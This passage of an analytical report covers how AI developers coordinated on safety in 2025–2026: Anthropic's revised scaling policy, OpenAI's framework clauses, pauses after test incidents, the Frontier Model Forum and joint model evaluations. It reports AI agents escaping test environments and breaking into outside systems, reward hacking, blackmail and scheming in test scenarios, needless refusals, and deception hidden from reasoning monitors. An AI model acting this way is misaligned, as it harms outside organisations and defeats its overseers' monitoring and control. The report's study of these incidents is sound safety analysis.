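| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the others, though the appendix does not include it. It describes the situation in which a company is under the most pressure to hurry. Even when Anthropic is ahead, the duty to delay lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so a rival can end it by catching up.

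After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added in April that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company goes a little further and says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the appendix does not require it. Rivals and the public can learn something about Anthropic's intentions from this statement, but it does not commit the company to pausing.

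The July version also redefines the threshold for highly capable models. Models now reach it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power grows threefold and training methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two years of such progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If AI systems did much of the research but the overall pace of progress stayed the same because other sources of progress were declining, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. The company concedes that this threshold has been hard to define.

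*Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, November 2026) reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy shortly before its stock-market launch. The Swedish article was written by AI and cites the Financial Times. The policy's promises about delay would apply only if the activated part was the threshold for automated research.

### Public goals and risk reports

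Version 3.0 added two kinds of document to make up for the weaker promise. One of them, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists safety goals that Anthropic calls public goals and "not hard commitments". The company reports whether it has met them. One goal from February 2026 was to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic finished on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The date and stated comparison make this goal easier to check than most safety promises, but Anthropic both chose the goal and decided that it had met it.

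A Risk Report, due every three to six months, must explain how dangerous Anthropic's models are, what protects against the danger and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. It covers publicly released models and some that only Anthropic's staff use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and lists ways the argument could be wrong.

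The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough to go ahead. Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that an independent researcher would need. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review in other cases, and it must approve the reviewers. This is an improvement on 2023, when no outsider had a guaranteed part in the process.

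In the reports, Anthropic may also justify going ahead partly on the grounds that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, an argument it ruled out in 2023. If it does, it must describe how it compares with those competitors and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

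### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that the thresholds had proved vague. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous. More powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but an uncertain result persuaded few of them.

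Governments had also begun to give more weight to growth and competitiveness than to safety. Finally, some of the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for a single company to implement. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which concluded that security against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

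The underlying concern was the collective action problem. If a careful developer stops and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Critics thought Anthropic was dropping its most important promise. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reported an exchange from autumn 2026 in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3.0 among the reasons to doubt the company, because it gave up unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied by listing costly things Anthropic had done anyway, including delaying Mythos, filtering biology questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to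 act in several cases.

Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but it is a weaker answer to Calvin, who complained about commitments. Rivals and governments can learn something about what Anthropic will do next year from its past conduct, but they could have learned more from a promise they had reason to trust. The same is true of Anthropic's decision late in 2026 to postpone training its next model until January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, says the company presented the delay as a voluntary step towards a higher standard.

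### A promise that costs more with time

A promise to stop is easy to make while stopping is a long way off. In September 2023 Anthropic had no model near ASL-3, and it had not yet written the requirements for ASL-4. It gained a reputation for responsibility at once and put off most of the burden. The promise is hardest to keep when a model has reached a threshold, the safeguards are not ready and competitors are about to release something similar. With no legal penalty, a company in that position will be tempted to rewrite the promise if a delay would hurt it more than the damage to its reputation.

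The policy's history partly fits this pattern. Anthropic met the ASL-3 requirements when they came due, and it credits the policy with pushing it to develop better filters for dangerous requests. Anthropic says the cost was reasonable, so this was a fairly mild test. The next threshold looked harder. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but said this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, it replaced the promise in version 3.0 of the policy.

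The timing does not prove that Anthropic acted in bad faith. A company that honestly discovered it could not meet its future obligations would also want to say so before they came due. Anthropic points out that it could instead have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, which outsiders would have found harder to notice. But the problem of competition was already known. Askell and colleagues had described it in 2019, and Anthropic had ruled out rivals' models as an excuse in its first policy. The critics are right that the 2023 promise proved unreliable on the point that mattered most.

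Anthropic has a better case that a promise which depends on competitors can be more useful, because it can give a rival a reason to be careful that an unconditional promise does not. In the two-company example with the original payoffs, suppose Anthropic chooses after seeing what its rival does. If Anthropic is careful whatever happens, the rival gets 3 for care and 4 for haste, so it does better by being hasty. If Anthropic copies the rival, the rival still gets 3 for care but only 1 for haste, so it does better by being careful.

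For this to work, the rival must believe that Anthropic will recognise its care and respond to it. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Its condition also covers all competitors that have a highly capable model or are close to one, so a single careless company releases Anthropic from this promise, however careful the others are.

Anthropic's policy also influenced other developers. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and the idea has since entered law in California, New York and the European Union. However, companies still write most of the rules for their most capable models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and describes voluntary commitments as both the arrangement in effect for these models and the one with the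 weakest design.

### Two clauses at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, also has an escape clause. It lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

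These conditions make it harder for a company to weaken its commitments quietly. The clause also takes effect only after a rival has acted, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay can end because Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. But if every developer had such a clause, each could lower its standards to just above those of the least careful company, which would then set the standard for all of them.

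The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, makes the opposite kind of promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in Felstead (2025), *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a paper on competition law). In a race between two companies, this would remove the dilemma, because the leader would no longer need to cut safety work to stay ahead. In a race among more companies, it would still remove one competitor.

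There is no public sign that OpenAI has used either clause. An adjustment under the Preparedness Framework would require an announcement, and none is known. OpenAI was still selling its models in competition with Anthropic and Google in the autumn of 2026, but this does not show that it has broken the Charter's promise, since it may believe that no rival is close enough to AGI or careful enough to qualify. OpenAI would have to make that judgement when a competitor was about to beat it, which is when it would have the most to lose by deciding to help.

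## Companies that stopped on their own: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic had withdrawn its general promise to pause, but both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped parts of their work that year. These were unilateral pauses, in which one developer halts some training, use or release of its models while its rivals are free to continue. Most followed accidents during testing or training, and they mainly affected models the public could not yet use.

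Developers train a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks such as repairing a program, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. An RL environment consists of a task, the software in which the model works on it and a rule for scoring the result. Models often run code and use other tools in these environments and in later tests, so a poorly isolated environment can give them access to other people's computers.

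### Harm before release

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for AI developers. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. The two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. On 4 August AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic later told prospective investors about four models that had reached outside systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

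None of these accidents involved a customer. Testers switch off a model's cyber safeguards to find out what it can do without them, so the version they test can be more dangerous than the one the company sells. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believes the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

Both companies had concentrated their monitoring elsewhere. OpenAI mostly monitored its leading RL runs and its staff's use of new models. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards.

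Internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model, is also a source of risk. Staff use new models to write code and do research, so a faulty model could damage the company's systems or affect later models. Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that AI involved in its research could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported.

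A staged or restricted release could not have protected the organisations whose systems the models entered. To protect such organisations, a developer has to take precautions during training and testing, and stop if those precautions fail.

### OpenAI from July to September

OpenAI described four halts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, and in *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later. The Press Trust of India and the Associated Press reported a fifth in late September.

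| When | What OpenAI stopped | Condition for restarting | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the July break-in | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | A check that each type of work could safely resume | Gradual |
| From 7 August | Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | A move to systems that met them | Gradual, with much work still on hold on 18 August |
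| For two weeks after the break-in | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Better-secured environments and wider monitoring | By 18 August |
| Until late August | The largest planned RL run | New safety and security requirements, and more evidence of alignment from smaller runs | 28 August |
| By 25 September | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards | Still paused when reported in late September |

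Alignment here means that a model behaves as its developers intend and accepts human oversight.

The break-in and Astra's skill at hacking triggered the August halts. OpenAI said on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" that Astra has a Critical level of cyber ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's safety framework requires stronger safeguards at that level during development as well as before release, so the company already had a reason to stop some of the work on Astra. OpenAI cited no such rule for the two-week pause, and said it now needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

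Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not stop everything and continued smaller training runs and tests, other research, and work on products for customers.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. This was six days after OpenAI restarted the large run, but holding that run back did not delay the release because the run was for later versions of Astra. OpenAI says it did delay parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks, but the length of the delay is unclear because it had not published an original release date.

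The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's limits on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused similar work with its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was permitted to do. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had said that GPT-6 Astra was far better at this than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

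### Anthropic from February to August

Anthropic had begun interrupting its work months before it reported any accidents. In February it discarded three days of RL training on Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. For example, the model added excessive disclaimers to score well on a measure of honesty. Anthropic returned to a version that predated this behaviour, changed the environments and resumed training. It describes this and later steps in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

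By spring, Anthropic's staff were producing RL environments faster than the company could check them. For about a month in April, it froze all changes to the environments it was using, and it found problems in more than 10% of them. It put those back into use only after fixing them. That spring, it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

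After the accidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also stopped using the riskier RL environments with unreleased models. Anthropic restarted its own tests after adding an automatic monitor that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person, and moving high-risk tests to better-sealed systems. It asked each outside testing partner to commit to a list of precautions, such as checking before every test that the environment is sealed and telling the model exactly which systems it may touch.

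By 31 August both kinds of test and most RL had resumed. Some environments were still closed, awaiting either human review or a better monitor. Anthropic had stopped only the riskier environments, so Nolan's (2026) report in Fortune that it had paused training of unreleased models makes the halt sound broader than it was.

On 14 August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios contrasted this with OpenAI's slowdown. Anthropic had probably already begun its own pause, but did not disclose it for another two weeks. The disclosure does not strictly contradict the earlier statement, because Anthropic had not paused all work on those models. Still, outsiders who compared the companies in mid-August would have got the wrong impression.

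### The delay announced in November

Anthropic paused again, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. By the company's account, the delay did not follow an accident. Amodei confirmed it in a post on X on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day, Amodei (2026) argued that halting AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies needed to slow down enough to develop AI safely. This approach is usually called pacing.

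According to *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*, a Reuters report on the essay published by Global News, Anthropic had moved the start from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. It had also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Postponing internal deployment is the most direct response to the danger of a model causing harm before release, but Anthropic gave few details about the postponement.

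The pause in general releases was to last until Anthropic could detect misuse better. Anthropic kept selling its existing models. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the pause either began after that date or did not cover such updates.

Anthropic also introduced a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called this an experiment. He wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

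Models cannot yet build their successors without people, but they already speed up the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), largely because of help from AI, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

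A 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research slows that research more when new models follow one another quickly. If a company trains a new frontier model every 120 days, the wait keeps the newest model out of the research for about 12% of that time. The older model can keep helping, so the company loses much less than 14 days of work. If automation shortened the cycle to 28 days, the wait would take up half of it. The wait slows Anthropic little now and would matter most if self-improvement became very fast, but by then Anthropic would also have much more to gain by dropping it.

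thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October stock-market filing as saying that its business would lose to rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement. He also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not pace the frontier alone. The November measures are a partial exception, since Anthropic adopted them without waiting for anyone else.

### What the pauses cost

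OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Fortune reported an outside estimate of $4 million to $15 million for a separate expense, the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the July break-in. For every 100 units of computing power OpenAI uses to run a monitored model, it uses roughly another 20 to monitor it, and it will continue to do so long after the pauses end.

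Amodei called Anthropic's delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay uses up about half of a three-month lead if rivals keep going. Amodei also puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, and six weeks would be roughly an eighth to a quarter of that. He had said in October that holding Mythos back from February to June probably used up much of Anthropic's lead of several months.

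Rivals kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The article is a repost and is hostile to Amodei's proposals, but the releases are public. They do not show how far Anthropic fell behind, because its delayed model would not have been ready by then even without the delay. Any sales Anthropic loses because of the delay will probably be lost in 2027.

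Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay appeared. The rise is poor evidence that investors didn't consider six weeks a serious loss, though they may have thought so. In its filing of 26 October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned that pauses could reduce revenue and leave it behind competitors. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical article in the Tech Trenches newsletter, adds that index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons.

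In the two-company example, a careful company with a hasty rival gets nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic gave up far less by pausing, because their pauses were short or partial and both companies kept selling their existing models. They also had selfish reasons to stop. Another break-in would have damaged OpenAI's reputation just as it was preparing to sell shares, and better protection for Anthropic's weights also protects its trade secrets. The pauses are good evidence that a developer will stop for a few weeks when caution also serves its own interests, but little evidence of what it would do if a long halt mainly benefited the public.

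### What the pauses achieved

OpenAI used the time to isolate risky work from the internet and extend its monitoring. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of all RL training and tests that involve tools. If monitoring indicates that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule may be more useful than the two-week pause, because employees know in advance when to stop.

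Astra never tried to get into the surrounding security systems in tests that imitated the conditions of the July break-in, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of them. OpenAI ran these tests itself. It attributes Astra's behaviour to several long-running alignment projects, so the pause may have contributed little.

The events of September suggest that the August work was not enough. OpenAI had designed its new controls so that no single breach would give a model access to the internet. About three weeks after OpenAI restarted the large run, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot, but OpenAI noticed and stopped the run.

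Anthropic has some evidence that its spring freeze was worthwhile. It trained a model on 80 environments that previous models had cheated in, or that reviewers had found easy to cheat in. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It had behaved much better before this training, and so did several of Anthropic's public models. Flawed environments can therefore produce dangerous behaviour, and removing them should reduce it. But Anthropic had deliberately concentrated the flaws in this experiment. It suspects that some flawed environments had slipped through its usual checks and may have contributed to its accidents, though it does not think cheating was the only cause.

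During the November delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company was also setting up new computing systems to protect model weights from theft. Amodei says the delay helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count does not separate serious flaws from trivial ones, so it is weak evidence of how much safer Anthropic became.

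A pause is useful only if the developer can tell when it is safe to continue. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment as severe as the accidents revealed. It has since added tests for the behaviours seen in those accidents, but says the most worrying behaviours are still hard to identify before release. A developer that restarts once its tests look good may therefore restart too early.

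### Whether outsiders could check

The public knows about the summer halts mainly because the companies described them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), for instance, was a report on Anthropic's own blog post. Customers can see when a company releases a model but not when it stops or starts a training run. OpenAI gave no start or end dates for its two-week pause, and Anthropic gave no start dates for its summer pauses.

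Tech Trenches makes the same complaint about the November delay. No outsider had seen the original schedule, and Anthropic alone will decide whether it has made enough progress to begin. The newsletter still believes Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a stock-market filing carries legal risk. This is a good reason to believe there was a delay, but it does not help anyone judge whether Anthropic was right to end it.

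Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access at a developer, could check both. Anthropic has begun working with some, and METR's staff were inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR's main finding, published on 5 November, was about the speed of progress, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. thezvi writes that developers are letting evaluators in but withholding some of the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

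The 14-day wait would be fairly easy to check if Anthropic recorded every use of a new model during that time and showed the record to an evaluator. The evaluator would also have to judge which projects counted as safety work, because a method that makes a model more reliable can also make it more capable. Amodei suggests in his essay that evaluators could make that judgement, but Tech Trenches found no commitment there to have anyone check the 14 days or to publish a record.

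## Rivals sharing safety findings: the Frontier Model Forum and the joint tests of 2025

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to discover similar accidents in its own tests, although the two companies had no agreement to slow down. In the mildest form of coordination, rivals likewise exchange information about safety, but each decides alone what to build and when to release it. Six large American companies do this through the Frontier Model Forum. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models.

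### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft launched the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta had joined by June 2026. That month, the Forum's executive director described it to American lawmakers as an industry-supported non-profit (Meserole, 2026). It therefore relies on support from the companies whose models it aims to make safer.

A developer that discovers a flaw in its own model has reasons to keep it secret, because the news could embarrass the developer or help attackers, but its rivals' models may well have the same flaw. In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share such information voluntarily. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out what it should cover, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The categories in this table come from the Forum's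 *FMF Information Sharing* and a later progress report.

| Kind of information | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws in a model or its safeguards | Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards), tampering with training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it | Likely attackers and their methods |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, acting without human control |

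Most of this concerns misuse, although a model's ability to act on its own also matters for loss of control.

About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking that could come from a researcher or an attacker. It says the exchanges helped members make their models safer, but it does not give the number of warnings or an example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had reported it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public list of jailbreaks would help criminals, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

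The text of the agreement is not fully public either. A contributor to an online discussion of AI safety wrote in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that they could not find out how, or whether, anyone would enforce it. The contributor still saw some value in a private channel, because a company's lawyers and press officers might let staff show rivals research that those officials would not want published.

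The Frontier Model Forum publishes some of its work, including briefs in early 2025 on setting capability thresholds and on reporting the results of biological safety tests.

*Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a web article that cites Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also began using the Forum against Chinese companies that copied their models. The three companies agreed to share ways of detecting distillation, the copying method, which trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Copies may lack the original's safeguards, so the agreement has some bearing on safety, but the companies were also protecting their sales. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that they would share a finding that could drive away customers.

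### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings and released their reports on the same day, 27 August.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies gave access through an API, the interface programmers use to connect their software to a model. They also relaxed some of the separate filters that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, and customers using ChatGPT or the Claude app had additional protection.

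Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describe Anthropic's side. They looked for cooperation with misuse, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), whistleblowing, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to evade oversight. In the largest test, a version of Claude played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually with no indication of which model it was scoring.

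GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack, and in most cases the simulated user only had to ask. The Claude models complied less often, though Opus 4 sometimes did when given a more elaborate pretext. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, in the worst cases encouraging a user's apparent delusions.

OpenAI (2025) tested whether the Claude models resisted jailbreaks, invented facts, schemed, or followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted. Scheming here meant acting against the developer's intentions or lying about it afterwards. In one scenario, the testers gave a model an impossible programming task and checked whether it falsely claimed to have finished.

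| Test | Run by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in fictional scenarios | Anthropic | o3 did it in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1% |
| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | About 4% of conversations for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Perfect scores for Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 |
| Factual questions without internet access | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but made more errors |
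| Scheming in 13 scenarios, each run 100 times | OpenAI | Almost no difference between the companies; o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall |

The refusals make it hard to say which model is safer. On one set of factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had a similar ratio of right to wrong answers. Suppose two models each get half of their answers right. If the first answers 30 questions out of 100, it makes 15 errors. If the second answers 90, it makes 45. The first model misleads people less often, but it gives them 30 fewer correct answers.

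Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch bad behaviour. OpenAI found that when o3 was about to deceive someone, it usually said so plainly in its reasoning, while Opus 4 tended to avoid such language even when it went on to deceive. OpenAI gave no figure for this, but the finding is useful because the difference affects how well developers can monitor a model.

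### How far to trust the results

Both reports contain findings that favour the rival, even though a company testing a competitor has an interest in making it look bad. Bowman and colleagues judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, though o4-mini did worse on misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Each company also had a reason to be fair, because it knew the other was about to publish results on its models.

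Neither company claimed that its comparison was exact. Anthropic had built its tools for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using them in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic had to change the blackmail scenarios for o3 and o4-mini, so their figures cannot be compared with those of the other models. It also could not see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI had a similar problem. It had developed many of its tests by looking for weaknesses in its own models, so the tests might have missed other weaknesses in the Claude models. OpenAI's automated grader also made mistakes. In one jailbreak test, with 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each, the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read many of the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader, which had marked some polite refusals as failures.

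The scenarios were deliberately extreme, so a 9% blackmail rate does not mean that o3 would blackmail anything close to 9% of its users. The tests are good evidence that a model can behave in a certain way, but they are not a reliable guide to how often it will or which company's models are safer.

All six models were already on sale, so the findings came too late to affect their release, but they could still help with later models. OpenAI said that Anthropic's results mostly confirmed its existing priorities, but that some tests, such as those for whistleblowing, covered more unusual situations. Both companies reported progress on misuse and sycophancy in newer models. But OpenAI had launched GPT-5 three weeks before the reports appeared, and it is unclear how much of the progress came from the exchange.

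### Whether they did it again

There is no public sign of a second exchange, but *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* (The Information, September 2026) reported that the companies had come close to one. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reported that the agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and promised not to keep the data.

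The accounts disagree about what happened next. Rai and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes the talks as still going on. Two days later, Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026) reported that the deal had collapsed after reaching the contracts stage. The Information's summary places the talks before the accidents of that summer, which fits Ehsan's version better, but nobody has confirmed the collapse. Even if completed, the deal would have left a large gap, because it covered models on sale, while most of the accidents happened during training or testing.

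Other developers have not joined such an exchange either, though researchers test several companies' models at once. In a study published by Anthropic, members of its fellowship programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between competing principles. Such testing does not require the companies to cooperate, and Bowman and colleagues expect open methods to spread more easily than joint exercises. Anthropic has released several of its tests for anyone to use.

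OpenAI has turned to embedded evaluators, giving them access to unreleased models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that the evaluators could receive source code and training data, which a company would be unlikely to show a competitor.

### Why sharing is easier to sustain than a slowdown

The companies gave up little to run the joint tests of 2025. Each gave the other access to models that any customer could buy, but with relaxed filters, and neither had to delay a product. OpenAI called the tests straightforward to run. Anthropic found them more of a burden and wrote that such exercises require "substantial logistical investment", but that meant staff time rather than lost sales.

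The joint tests also gave both sides results they would have struggled to produce alone, because one team cannot try every possible test scenario and the people who built a model may overlook its weaknesses.

A simple example shows why a company might keep sharing safety findings with a rival. Suppose two companies exchange one finding every quarter, and each loses 1 point by preparing a finding and gains 5 by receiving one. If both always share, each nets 4 points a quarter, or 16 over a year. If one withholds its findings from the start, it gets 5 points in the first quarter. Its total for the year stays at 5 if the rival notices and stops sharing, but reaches 20 if the rival never notices.

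The arrangement therefore depends on others noticing when a company withholds its findings. If two companies have promised to test each other's models and publish on the same day, everyone can see when one report is missing. Withholding is harder to detect under the Forum's agreement, because a member that reports no new flaws may simply have found none.

If a company shares safety findings honestly and its rival does not, it has wasted the effort of preparing a few findings. If it slows down while its rival secretly continues training, it could lose customers and a technical lead that it may never recover. Companies can therefore start sharing with much less trust than they would need to slow down together.

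### What sharing leaves to each company

Companies risk little by sharing, partly because they choose what to share. A company can report a jailbreak it has already fixed and keep quiet about one that would force it to withdraw a product. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) accepts that sharing is voluntary and often informal, and wants clearer protections for companies that do it. Such protections would make it less risky to reveal a serious flaw, but a company could still withhold it.

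Developers outside the Forum may never hear the warnings. Its six members do not include xAI or the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Even then, a warning would help the public only if those developers acted on it.

No company has to act on a shared finding. In presentation slides, the Frontier Model Forum contrasts information sharing with incident reporting, in which a company must tell an authority about an accident within a fixed time. An authority with legal powers may then demand changes, while a competitor can only give advice. For their joint tests in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had not agreed on any result that would require a company to repair or withdraw a model.

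In the two-company example, sharing does little to reduce the 4 that a company gets by being hasty while its rival is careful.

In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body that might go further, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its model was FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 and planned to do so without government oversight. By the start of December, no launch had been reliably confirmed.

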